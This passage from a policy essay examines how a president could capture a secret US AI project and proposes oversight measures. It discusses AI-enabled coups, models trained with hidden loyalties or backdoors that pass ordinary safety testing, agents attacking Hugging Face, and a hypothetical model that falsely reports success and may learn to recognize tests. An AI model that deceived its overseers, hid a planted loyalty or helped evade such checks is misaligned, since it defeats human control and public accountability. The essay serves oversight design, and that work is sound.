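Executive capture means that a head of government or a small group uses a state program to serve or entrench themselves, out of reach of other institutions. An American president could resist an inspector like Norway's by claiming that the Constitution lets him alone decide who sees classified information. If he also controlled a secret AI project, he could use that claim to hide what he was doing with the project. No public evidence shows that a president has tried to capture an AI project, but the law and the technology might let one succeed.

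### The President writes the rules

Presidents set the classification rules by executive order, and each can replace a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress. They have repeatedly changed the rule for doubtful cases. In 1978 President Carter told officials not to classify information if they reasonably doubted the need to. Reagan reversed this in 1982, Clinton restored a version of Carter's rule in 1995, George W. Bush deleted it in 2003, and Obama put it back in 2009.

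A president may not have to publish a change to an executive order. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had read secret opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, described one of them on the Senate floor. According to that opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has modified or waived it. If the opinion is right, a president could exempt one program from the ban on using classification to hide lawbreaking while the public still believed the ban applied.

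### A laborer at a submarine base

The broadest claims about the President's control over secrets rest on a job dispute involving Thomas Egan, a laborer at a naval facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In 1983 the Navy denied him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, his failure to disclose two earlier gun convictions, and his past drinking problems. Every job at the facility required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees.

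In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what it called a "narrow question": whether federal law let the Merit Systems Protection Board review the Navy's reasons for denying an employee a security clearance. The Court held, 5 to 3, that it did not. The board could check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed the proper procedure. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction of how someone might behave, which outsiders without expertise cannot sensibly review.

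Blackmun also wrote that the President's authority to classify information and control access to it comes primarily from his role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Government lawyers have relied on that passage ever since. In 2003 a Justice Department official cited the case to a Senate committee as support for the President's "exclusive power" over clearances. In several statements on defense spending laws, President George W. Bush used the same reasoning to reserve the right to start a special access program without giving Congress the 30 days' notice those laws required.

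*Egan* does not support such broad claims. A president can have a power without a statute and still have to obey a statute that limits it. Blackmun wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress had not tried to control access to the Navy's secrets, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could. Louis Fisher reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions involving *Egan* and found that people have often misunderstood it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The case also concerned an employee, so the justices never considered whether a president could refuse to brief a Senate committee.

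Under *Egan*, a president could remove a researcher who objected to his plans from a secret project by having officials revoke her clearance, and the board could not review their reasons. President Trump has used clearances against opponents, withdrawing access to classified information from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and several others in March 2025. Judges have intervened when the motive looked unconstitutional. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down Trump's order against the law firm Perkins Coie, which had included suspending its lawyers' clearances, and the administration appealed. But that order was public and attacked the firm by name. A researcher who lost her clearance without explanation would find it much harder to prove a bad motive.

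### The limits Congress has set

Congress has passed several laws that restrict the President's control over secrets. Presidents have usually followed them, so courts have had few occasions to decide how far these laws bind a president who refuses to comply.

| Limit | What it requires | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted Data stays secret until officials remove it from the category by a procedure set in the act | A judge enforced it against *The Progressive*, but no court is known to have decided whether a president could ignore it |
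| Covert action law | The President must approve each action in writing and report it to Congress | Reagan withheld a report for ten months, and no court ruled on whether he could |
| Special access program law | The Pentagon must report each year and give notice before starting a program | Bush claimed that he could sometimes skip the notice, and no court ruled on the claim |
| Appropriations | The executive may spend only what Congress has provided, on the terms Congress sets | The Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Congress could use this power to limit secrecy agreements |

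In January 1986 Reagan approved arms sales to Iran in writing and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Officials also sent profits from the sales to rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. The intelligence committees learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. The Justice Department then argued that a president had almost unlimited discretion over when to report. Congress tightened the reporting law in 1991 but still allowed a president to delay notice in rare cases.

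In December 1987, Congress passed a provision, Section 630, that barred the executive from spending money to enforce certain secrecy agreements that federal employees had to sign. Some members feared that the agreements would stop employees from reporting misconduct to Congress. A federal judge ruled that Section 630 violated the Constitution. The U.S. Department of Justice defended his ruling in the Supreme Court, arguing that Article II of the Constitution gives the President authority to classify information and decide whom to trust with it. In 1989 the justices vacated the ruling and told the judge to avoid the constitutional question if he could. No later decision has settled whether Congress can make a president share information he wants to keep secret.

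### The argument for capture

The argument that a president could capture a secret AI project can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A president can largely decide who knows what a secret AI project is doing.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of many people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize or keep power.
3. The people who control an AI system's training can make it loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.
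4. Therefore, a president could use a secret AI project to disable the checks on his power before anyone outside knew.

The legal record supports the claim about who knows of the project, at least as long as nobody leaks and Congress does not force disclosure. The claims about AI come mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. In the report, "coup" means any illegitimate seizure of power by a small group, including one led by a sitting president.

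Davidson and colleagues note that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and experts to make plans, and any of them may refuse. They describe three ways advanced AI could weaken this protection. A leader could replace people with systems trained to obey him rather than the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and that loyalty might pass to later models if the first ones helped build them. Or a small group could have sole use of systems with unmatched abilities, such as hacking, planning and weapons design.

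A secret project would make all three easier, because few people would see how the models were trained or what they were asked to do. But a model in a sealed data center has no power over soldiers, courts or elections until someone uses it outside, and other people might then notice. The conclusion follows only if the captured system can reach important institutions without people finding out whom it serves.

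The model might reach users through ordinary procurement, for instance through the Department of War's GenAI.mil platform. Thousands of people could then come to depend on a model whose loyalties none of them had checked. Wide use would also bring some risk of discovery, because some users might notice if the model behaved strangely.

### Would people still refuse?

South Korea showed how much a leader can depend on other people's obedience. Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol unexpectedly declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 present voted to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

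Yoon kept his plan secret from the Assembly and most of his cabinet, and he still failed. Secrecy helped him surprise his opponents, but it could not make anyone obey him. His case counts against the simple argument that secrecy is enough for a president to take control. It also supports Davidson and colleagues' concern, since machines trained to obey Yoon would not have hesitated as the soldiers did.

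AI is more likely to replace reluctant officials than reluctant soldiers, at least at first. To occupy a parliament without soldiers, a president would need large numbers of autonomous weapons, which would be hard to hide, while replacing office workers would take only software. The Justice Department officials who forced President Bush to change his surveillance program in 2004 objected because they had read the legal opinions and knew what the NSA was doing. If an AI system wrote the opinions and ran the surveillance, a president might still need the attorney general's signature, but fewer people would know enough to advise the attorney general not to sign.

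A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. A system with goals of its own could then take power for itself. The unplanned attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that this danger is real. It might deter a careful leader, but a reckless or desperate one might go ahead anyway, and the country could then lose control to the AI as well as to the leader.

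### Could a builder hide a loyalty?

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A trigger of this kind is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a politician, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests with a deliberately planted fault intact.

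A second Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, tested whether people could find such a fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result is only suggestive because there were so few teams, and nobody had strong reasons to protect the objective. It is still relevant to secrecy because a classified project would deny outsiders the access that the successful teams had.

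Public use can expose cruder kinds of bias. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost immediately, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who ran xAI, before answering controversial questions. These faults were easy to notice and weren't part of an attempt to seize power. If a secret model with a few hundred users had the same faults, only people who worked for the government might ever see them.

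### Rival agencies, leaks and money

Agencies compete for money and influence, so one might expose another's abuse if it knew about it. People from several agencies would probably work close to the Department of War's proposed AI computers. But a president could tell only a few people in each agency what the project was really used for, and choose people who would not object. During the first years of the Stellar Wind surveillance program, even the NSA's own lawyers could not read the legal opinion behind it.

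Secrets leak, but often slowly, and the surveillance programs stayed hidden for years. A president who needed only a year or two to entrench himself could do so before the project leaked. The project's purpose would be easier to hide than its existence, since a large data center needs chips, power and construction workers. Insiders exposed the surveillance programs, but if AI did more of a project's work, fewer people would be in a position to expose it.

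Congress has more control over a project's money, especially early on. Computers on the scale of the Department of War's plan cost tens of billions of dollars, and a president could not easily find that much without a vote in Congress. Once the government owns the computers, a president needs much less money to change what they are used for. Legislators could cut off funding for running them, but they would first have to suspect misuse.

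Presidents can also redirect money they already have. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Trump had the Pentagon pay troops with about $8 billion in unspent research funds. Several budget experts doubted that this was legal, but few legislators wanted to stop soldiers from being paid. Covert misuse of an AI project would be far less popular if discovered, but the episode shows that a spending limit works only when enough members of Congress are willing to enforce it.

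### Private laboratories could be captured too

Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. A company's leader could also train models to serve him. Voters cannot remove him, and a board cannot always do so. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees could overrule the board because the company could not function without them. If AI did most of the research, employees would lose the power to support or oppose a chief executive in this way.

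A private company that owns an AI system can openly oppose how the government wants to use it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute became public because the company could refuse, talk to reporters and go to court. Employees of a government laboratory who objected to the same uses could resign, but they could not lawfully explain why.

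A government project would also combine a powerful model with police, armed forces and the authority to classify information. A company leader would have to win over or deceive officials to gain control of any of those government powers. If the government became the only builder of frontier models, nobody outside it would have an equally capable system to search for hidden faults in the government's models. Secret work at a private company could also be dangerous, but a president has a lawful way to punish people who reveal his secrets, while a chief executive mostly has to rely on contracts.

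### Watchdogs the President can dismiss

The executive branch has its own watchdogs, who hold clearances and can inspect a secret program without waiting for a leak. The President's power over them has grown considerably since January 2025.

On January 24 of that year, four days after he returned to office, Trump dismissed most of the inspectors general of the large departments, 17 by CBS News's count. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes the notice as a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. According to Government Executive (2025), the White House had called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

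Eight of them sued. The lead plaintiff, Robert Storch, had been inspector general of the Defense Department, the post most likely to cover a military AI project. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she did not reinstate anyone. She did not think losing 30 days in office justified an injunction, since Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again after that period. She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the President's removal powers. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

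Even if the notice rule could not have saved the inspectors' jobs, 30 days' warning would have let a congressional committee ask an inspector what he was investigating while he still had access to his files. Trump nominated several replacements within months. They have the same legal powers, but they know their predecessors were fired. Even an inspector with a secure job would not be wholly independent, because the law lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry into intelligence or sensitive operations on national security grounds, as long as he tells Congress why.

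Three days after the dismissals, Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, all Democrats. This left one member on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum. The board had written the most thorough public account of the telephone records program. Without a quorum it cannot start new investigations or issue formal reports, although its staff can continue some work. Two of the former members sued, and a judge found their removal unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within weeks. The board is not known to have regained a quorum by December 2026.

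In the same period, Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. By law, the president could remove Dellinger only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump claimed none of these. WBHM's *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules* reports that a court let the dismissal take effect in March 2025 while Dellinger challenged it. Dellinger then dropped the case.

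On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court gave presidents much firmer legal ground for such dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6 to 3 that Congress could not stop the President from removing a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected the heads of independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on his behalf. Texas Standard reported that the Court voted 5 to 4 the same day to let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), the Court ruled narrowly in Cook's case, faulting the administration for not letting her argue her case before Trump fired her.

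The reach of *Slaughter* is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not fully define executive power, though it included making regulations, judging cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf. The Court also left open whether a president can directly remove "inferior officers", whom department heads appoint and supervise. A board that only investigated a secret AI project and reported to Congress might fall outside the ruling, because it would not regulate anyone. A board that could stop a training run would be a far better check, but courts would be more likely to rule that it exercised executive power and that the President could dismiss its members.

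When a whistleblower comes forward, Congress also depends on officials whom the President can dismiss. An intelligence employee with an urgent complaint normally takes it to an inspector general. The inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who must pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's call with the President of Ukraine. Inspector General Michael Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and it became public within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

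### The Super Intelligence Force

The director of national intelligence, who is at the end of that chain, now also coordinates the administration's AI policy. On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named for the President's preferred term for AI. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become director two months earlier.

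The force is not a government AI project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the force will not function as a research laboratory. Its main job is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the report would be due around February 1, 2027. The force is to review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend improvements that need no new legal powers, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of its charter, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials said it would leave the main responsibility for managing risk to industry.

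Its membership would give few people outside the President's control a say. Vice President JD Vance is a member, along with the defense and treasury secretaries and Wiles. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the President can now dismiss at will. NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* lists two outside advisers, the venture capitalist David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. None of the reported members or advisers is a legislator, a judge or an independent safety researcher, though Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies.

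None of this is evidence of capture. Presidents often use committees of trusted officials to coordinate policy, and Trump announced this one publicly with a deadline. But the committee's closeness to him could make it hard to examine. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that FOIA did not cover a task force of senior officials that President Reagan had set up to advise him on regulation. Courts might decide that it does not cover Clayton's group either.

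According to Hindustan Times, the administration can extend the force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to a government agency. Creating a new agency by statute would let Congress debate its powers and budget. If Trump instead moved the work to an existing intelligence agency, he would not need a vote, and more of the work could become classified.

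## Proposals for overseeing a secret AI project

A president who controls the clearances, the watchdogs and the choice of agency can defeat any oversight that depends on his cooperation. Since 2025 several writers have proposed designs that might be harder to defeat. Two of the main proposals cover a government AI project, and another two cover private companies' models, though parts of them would also apply to a government project. It helps to judge each proposal by who would learn what and how soon, who could stop the work, and who could overrule a decision to stop it.

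*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most AI companies' own safety rules use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say.

### A board that could stop the training

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project. She says there are four priorities but lists only three: finding out how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keeping the option to abandon the race, and planning from the start for what happens if the project succeeds.

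Her seven safety features are rapid reporting of dangers, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, internal audit with separate risk monitoring, a division that tracks rivals and prepares for crises, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on using AI for the project's own research.

Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Their reports would go to the board, chosen executive branch officials, the auditors and the risk monitors. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an alert system modeled on CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

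Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated officer, who would not interact with the model, so that it could not manipulate them. The employee would have to justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors within about an hour. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior executive official would learn of it within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume the run. The President could also order a halt.

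The board would vote before training began, after its first main stage, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority. Checks this early make sense because, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out, a company's staff could misuse an unreleased model, a thief could steal it, or it could act against its developers' wishes.

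Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing the board much as the government chooses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The President appoints up to five experts, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, so Congress would have to pass a law to give the AI board its binding power.

The plan is much stronger on safety than on democratic control. Legislators would not receive the technical reports and would learn of problems mainly from an inspector general, whose findings reach Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse also excludes the concentration of power from her scope. She wrote before the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, which probably lets the President dismiss the members of such a board.

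### The nuclear chain of command

Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They want controls "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. They also want a way to eventually bring the technology's benefits to ordinary Americans.

Copying the US system for controlling nuclear weapons exactly would give one person sole control over the AI system. Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. Crews must work in pairs, and coded locks stop them from arming a weapon without authorization. These measures prevent subordinates from acting without the President but do not restrain the President.

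The President has this authority mainly because enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour. A training run takes weeks or months, which leaves time to get a second person's consent. A launch order is also a single event that everyone involved would recognize, whereas officials might give an AI system thousands of tasks a day. The Harrises' goal would therefore require a second decision-maker whom the President does not control, and records of what people asked the system to do.

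### Secret tests and public rules

Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, wrote *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) just after the White House decided to keep secret the framework for reviewing companies' models. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn.

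She would keep the test details classified, but officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. They would also publish yearly figures on how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If they restricted a model, they would have to say so promptly and give a reason. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the program would expire unless Congress renewed it.

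Under these rules, the public would learn little about any one model in a government AI project. But if the project reported thirty reviews in a year and no restrictions, legislators would know to ask why.

De Mooy wants a model to go ahead by default when the time for review runs out, which protects a company from officials who stall. That rule would have to change for a model built by the government, because the government would benefit from giving the reviewers too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in a proposed framework for companies, under which developers could release a model if the government's testing center missed its deadline. A government project should have to wait for approval however long the review takes.

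Most of De Mooy's questions still had no public answer in October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the situation in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to models, and with it the chance to publish findings that the US government would not.

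### Power to block a model

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with the power to stop AI development. He named five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities.

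Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Officials could use a defined procedure to block training, internal use or release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. The public would hear about serious incidents, but companies could share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators only, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes.

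A company could presumably challenge a block on its model in court. If the government were the developer, the agency that could block the model would answer to the same President as the project. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both safeguards would largely disappear under a government project, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations and the state secrets privilege would defeat many lawsuits.

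The proposal for embedded evaluators would transfer best to a secret laboratory, because an evaluator with an employee's access could notice things that nobody had put in a report.

### What a working system would need

A specialized committee, like the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, would give Congress some members and aides who understood the project. The committee's technical staff would need to run the models as well as read about them. Limiting how long members serve on the committee would make them less likely to become advocates for the project.

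The committee could not order a halt by itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President, who may veto it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests approving major government uses of AI through a process loosely resembling the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Congress could do something similar by funding the project in stages and voting before each stage.

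Cleared outside reviewers would check the safety case and the raw test results. Kokotajlo's middle course would give thousands of researchers monitored access to the models, while the smaller group of reviewers would also see the training methods. People with clearances must normally get official approval before publishing anything about secret work, so the reviewers would need a legal right to publish a short dissent within a fixed number of days. The dissent would say that they rejected the safety case and name the general kind of danger. Officials could remove technical details but not the conclusion.

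Reports to legislators should go out automatically. A date, an amount of computing or a failed test would be a clearer trigger than the seriousness of an event, which officials can dispute. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but its scope is uncertain. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

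Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 would have given companies 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The deadline also matters because a project could start using a dangerous model in less time than that.

Secrecy should expire unless someone outside the project renews it in writing. A test result might become public after 18 months, or sooner if a commercially available model achieved the same result, while a training method could stay secret for longer.

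Employees need a way to object without losing their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines a technical objection. The employee could stay anonymous by having a colleague speak for her, and she could appeal. Whistleblower law also needs changing. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but this is hard to prove for an AI system that has not yet done harm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Employees should also be able to go directly to the committee, so that no agency head could hold up a complaint.

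Finally, the project needs records that its leaders cannot secretly change. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash, which changes if even one letter of the file changes. If each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, altering an old entry changes every later hash. The project would send the latest hash to the committee and the inspector general each day. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but an inspector could later use it to check that nobody had rewritten the log. The inspector could not use it to detect an event that nobody recorded or to recover a deleted file, so the computers would have to make the entries automatically and someone outside the project would have to keep an encrypted copy.

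### A training run that shows deception

Suppose a classified project is halfway through training a model when an evaluator tests the model on 1,000 programming tasks. In 40 of them, the model fails but reports success, even though its working notes record the failure. The project's director has promised the President a demonstration in a month.

| Day | A project with none of these safeguards | A project with all of them |
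|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator tells her team leader, who suspects a flaw in the test. Training continues. | The evaluator has the run halted. The log records her results, and that day's hash goes to the inspector general. |
| 2 | The team leader adds training examples that penalize false reports. | The committee's staff receive an automatic notice and remind the project to keep every version of the model. |
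| 5 | The retraining continues. | Outside reviewers begin testing a copy inside the secure site. |
| 10 | The model passes the original test. It may have become honest or learned to recognize the test. | Three of the five reviewers find the same behavior on new tasks. The other two still suspect the test. |
| 14 | The director tells the White House that his team has fixed a minor problem. | The developers retrain a copy. It passes the old test but still gives false reports on unfamiliar tasks. |
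| 21 | The team prepares the demonstration. | The board votes 3 to 2 to resume, but the law requires four votes. The run stays stopped. |
| 30 | The President sees the demonstration. The model starts writing code to train its successor. | A public notice says that the project has stopped a run because of doubts about control. |
| 60 | Engineers delete the early versions to save space. | The developers return to an earlier version and change the training method. The board approves the new safety case. |

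In the first project, each person passes on a slightly more reassuring account than the one they received, and the best evidence is gone by the time anyone outside asks questions. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

The President could dismiss the two board members who voted no. But if the law required four votes out of all five seats, the three remaining members could not approve the run either, and the Senate would have to confirm replacements. He could also order the director to ignore the board. The log would record that training had restarted, and the committee would learn of it within a day, but Congress would have to decide whether to stop him.

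The safeguards delayed the project by two months, which was unnecessary if the two skeptical reviewers were right about the test. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The safeguards also depend on the evaluator noticing the false reports, so a model that hid its deception better could go undetected in both projects.

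### Does each new overseer make a leak more likely?

Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, but the increase depends on how many people already know it. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* were one in a thousand, a project with 500 insiders would have a 39 percent chance of a leak in a year. Adding 40 overseers would raise it to 42 percent, while adding 10,000 outside researchers instead would make a leak almost certain.

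People with access to the project do not all pose the same risk of a leak. A legislator may have political reasons to talk to a reporter, and an engineer can steal far more than an overseer who reads summaries. The content of a leak also matters more than the fact that one occurred.

A project could give more people access to its less sensitive information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates four kinds of information: organization charts and policies; internal reports; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs and code. Technical material allows a better audit but creates a greater security risk. The whole oversight committee could see the first three kinds, while a few aides and reviewers examined the technical material inside the secure site. Access for a group as large as ten thousand outside researchers should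 be limited to what the project could survive losing control of.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a saboteur could keep halting the training by feigning concern for safety. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. She also considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but a request might come too late if a model were about to escape control.

### Who clears the reviewers?

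Outside testers of private models already depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. One expert told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). In a secret project, a reviewer who lost her clearance might have no other way to do the same work.

Congress could have a different agency grant the reviewers' security clearances, give the reviewers fixed terms and let a judge review any dismissal. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Egan* leaves some room for such a law, but a president would probably call it unconstitutional.

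Overseers might also get less access in practice than they are formally granted. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A secret project would have stronger reasons to withhold information.

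The reviewers' independence also matters. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Amodei, charges that the people likely to audit AI companies have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article is a polemic, but the field is small, and many experts have worked for the leading laboratories or received money from the same donors. Anthropic's June proposals would have required evaluators to have no financial ties to the companies they evaluate, and would have required a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. For a government project, the committee could draw reviewers by lot from an approved list.

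### If Congress learns and does nothing

Even if Congress received every report on time, it might not act. AI legislation has largely stalled there, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though that may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Even legislators who want to act disagree about how far to go. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams), while Amodei calls even a pause infeasible and undesirable.

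Funding the project in stages could make inaction by Congress less dangerous. If Congress had already paid for the whole project, stopping it would take a new law, which the President could veto, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If the money came in stages, either chamber could block the next stage by refusing to approve it. Some members would still vote for the money out of habit, or because they feared being blamed if China moved ahead, but they would vote after the committee had seen the test results.

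## Whether a secret national AI project could be democratically legitimate

Funding a government AI project in stages would give Congress repeated votes on it. Most voters would still know little about what their representatives had paid for, even though the project might make decisions that changed all their lives. This raises the question of whether it could make such decisions legitimately. A government's power is legitimate if the government has a right to rule that citizens have reason to accept.

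Legitimacy is different from legality. A waived special access program is lawful even though most of the legislators who fund it don't know what it does. A citizen can agree that this is legal and still ask why she should accept the result. Legitimacy is also different from popularity. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but nobody had asked them beforehand whether to build the bomb. An unpopular tax, by contrast, can be legitimate if a fairly elected legislature passed it and the next one can repeal it.

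### The argument against a secret project

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A government may make decisions that bind people only if those people can authorize or reject them, directly or through representatives.
2. People cannot authorize or reject something they do not know exists.
3. A government AI project could make decisions that bind everyone and that nobody can reverse.
4. Therefore, a project whose existence is secret has no right to make those decisions.

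The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska writes in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA, that authorization requires citizens to remain "co-authors" of the policies that bind them. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson wrote in 1996 that citizens who don't know a secret exists are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers", a line quoted in David Pozen's law review article *Deep Secrecy* (2010).

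The claim about AI is the least certain because it rests on forecasts, such as Davidson and colleagues' about coups and Kokotajlo's about faulty superhuman systems. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, a secret project might waste money and invade people's privacy, but voters could later repair much of the damage.

Irreversibility matters because a common defense of secrets is that voters can judge them afterward. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that publicity eventually can do no more harm, though he admitted that it was hard to say when in defense and foreign affairs. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Rahul Sagar responds by citing Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

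The conclusion applies only to a project whose existence is secret. It denies officials the right to make binding decisions but not the right to do research, since a hidden laboratory that studied models and never used them would bind only the taxpayers who funded it.

### Approving the rules in advance

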